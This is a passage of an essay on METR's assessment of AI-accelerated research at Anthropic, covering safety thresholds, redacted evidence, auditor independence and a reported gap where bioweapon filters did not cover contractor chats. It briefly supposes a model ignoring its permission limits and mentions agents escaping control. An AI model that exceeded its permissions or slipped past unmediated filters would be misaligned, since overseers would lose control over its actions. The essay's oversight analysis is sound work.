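In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. According to Thezvi, the estimate in the card is a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

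These figures and METR's have different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to the same research without it, while METR's figure of 2 compares the current pace with the pace before October 2025, whatever the cause of the change. METR guesses that the pace would be 1.2 without AI's added help, which implies that the added help speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7. Compared with having no AI at all, the factor would be higher, because AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period. The different baselines may therefore explain part of the apparent disagreement, though METR had read the private report when it called the public one an understatement.

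The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of the assessment and the policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

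### Pace, stability and the missing kernel

METR examined results, inputs and opinions: scores, compute, headcount, code, surveys and interviews. It did not examine a kernel, because Anthropic's research pipeline has none. It also did not try to prove that the process is stable in any sense.

The assessment bears most directly on bounded growth, under which the index should have slowed down. Instead, it sped up. But two growth rates, one from before October 2025 and one from after, are not enough to determine what happens next. The pace might stay at 1.9 times its old value, which would mean that Anthropic had made a single step up. It might rise by the same factor again, to 1.9² ≈ 3.6 times its old value. Or it might fall back to its old value if late 2025 brought a few discoveries that nobody can repeat.

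METR looked for obstacles that would make the slower outcomes more likely, and found no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that this will change soon.

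On generalization stability the evidence is thinner. The index summarizes performance on benchmarks, and METR itself warns that these may exaggerate real improvement.

None of the data concerns behavioural stability. If a model doubled its developers' speed but also ignored the limits on its permissions, the index would record only the speedup. METR separately studied a related question in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

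In August, Anthropic disclosed a mistake that an examination of its fixed safeguards could have caught. The company uses classifiers, small filtering models, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Testing the filters would not have revealed the gap, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on.

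This violates the first condition for a security kernel, that it must mediate every access. An auditor could have looked for this failure by listing every route to the model and checking that each one passed through the filter. The check requires no theory of how the model works, only access to the company's systems and someone assigned to do it.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it asked the company to complete an assurance checklist meant to confirm the assumptions behind the argument. A similar checklist for a kernel audit could include "no other program can write to the scaffold" and "the log contains every rejected change". However, METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers, and someone would still need to test a company's signed answers to verify them.

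### Redactions and who controls publication

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before METR published it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

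These rules prevent a company from quietly reversing the verdict, but they do not let anyone else check it. Thezvi takes METR to imply that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, but METR is more cautious. It writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert who saw the same data might reasonably have reached 1.4 or 2.5.

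Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

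The roadmap argument is partly convincing, since a method that speeds up research at one company would probably work at another. It is also convenient for the company, because it covers exactly the evidence that outsiders would need to challenge it. But it gives no reason to keep the full version from a second group of auditors bound by the same confidentiality. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Meanwhile, METR could publish a cryptographic hash of the unredacted report, so that a court or regulator who later obtained the text could confirm that nobody had changed it.

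Audits do not always require redaction on this scale. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. But that assessment dealt with the risk that agents escape control. Studying what makes research faster involves trade secrets much more directly, so audits of self-improvement will probably be the most heavily redacted.

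### Money and independence

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Companies do give it access to models and free tokens. At Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis.

This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the company's goodwill. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may not be invited back, and if other companies also decide not to invite it, it cannot do this kind of work elsewhere. It is somewhat reassuring that METR publicly called one Anthropic report inadequate and another an understatement, and still got access to the company's data after the first criticism. According to thezvi, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

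Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could become the largest such offering ever. It is hard to know which way this financial pressure worked, because fast progress might attract investors but evidence of danger might put them off.

An auditor that does other business with the company has a stronger conflict of interest. If a consulting firm earns far more from selling or installing a developer's products than from auditing the developer, it could lose the larger contract over a harsh audit. Financial auditing has long had the same problem, and since 2002 US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit and required them to rotate the partner in charge. Similar rules would be easy to write for AI audits, but few organisations have the necessary expertise, and many of them already work with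 the developers.

Anthropic has also committed to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on a continuing basis. The commitment followed a 12 September essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from that programme and is a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful.

When a system changes every week, evaluators who stay at the company have a clear advantage over those who visit. METR's staff left on 29 October and could not have seen a change made in November. An embedded evaluator could examine a change to the training process before it takes effect and ask why the team rejected the alternatives. But evaluators who share an office with a research team for years may come to share its assumptions. They would also need the right to publish, or at least to warn a regulator,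 since otherwise the company could keep their findings to itself.

The law so far requires little auditing inside AI companies. In Illinois, large AI developers must undergo outside audits from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can still decide how much its auditor sees.
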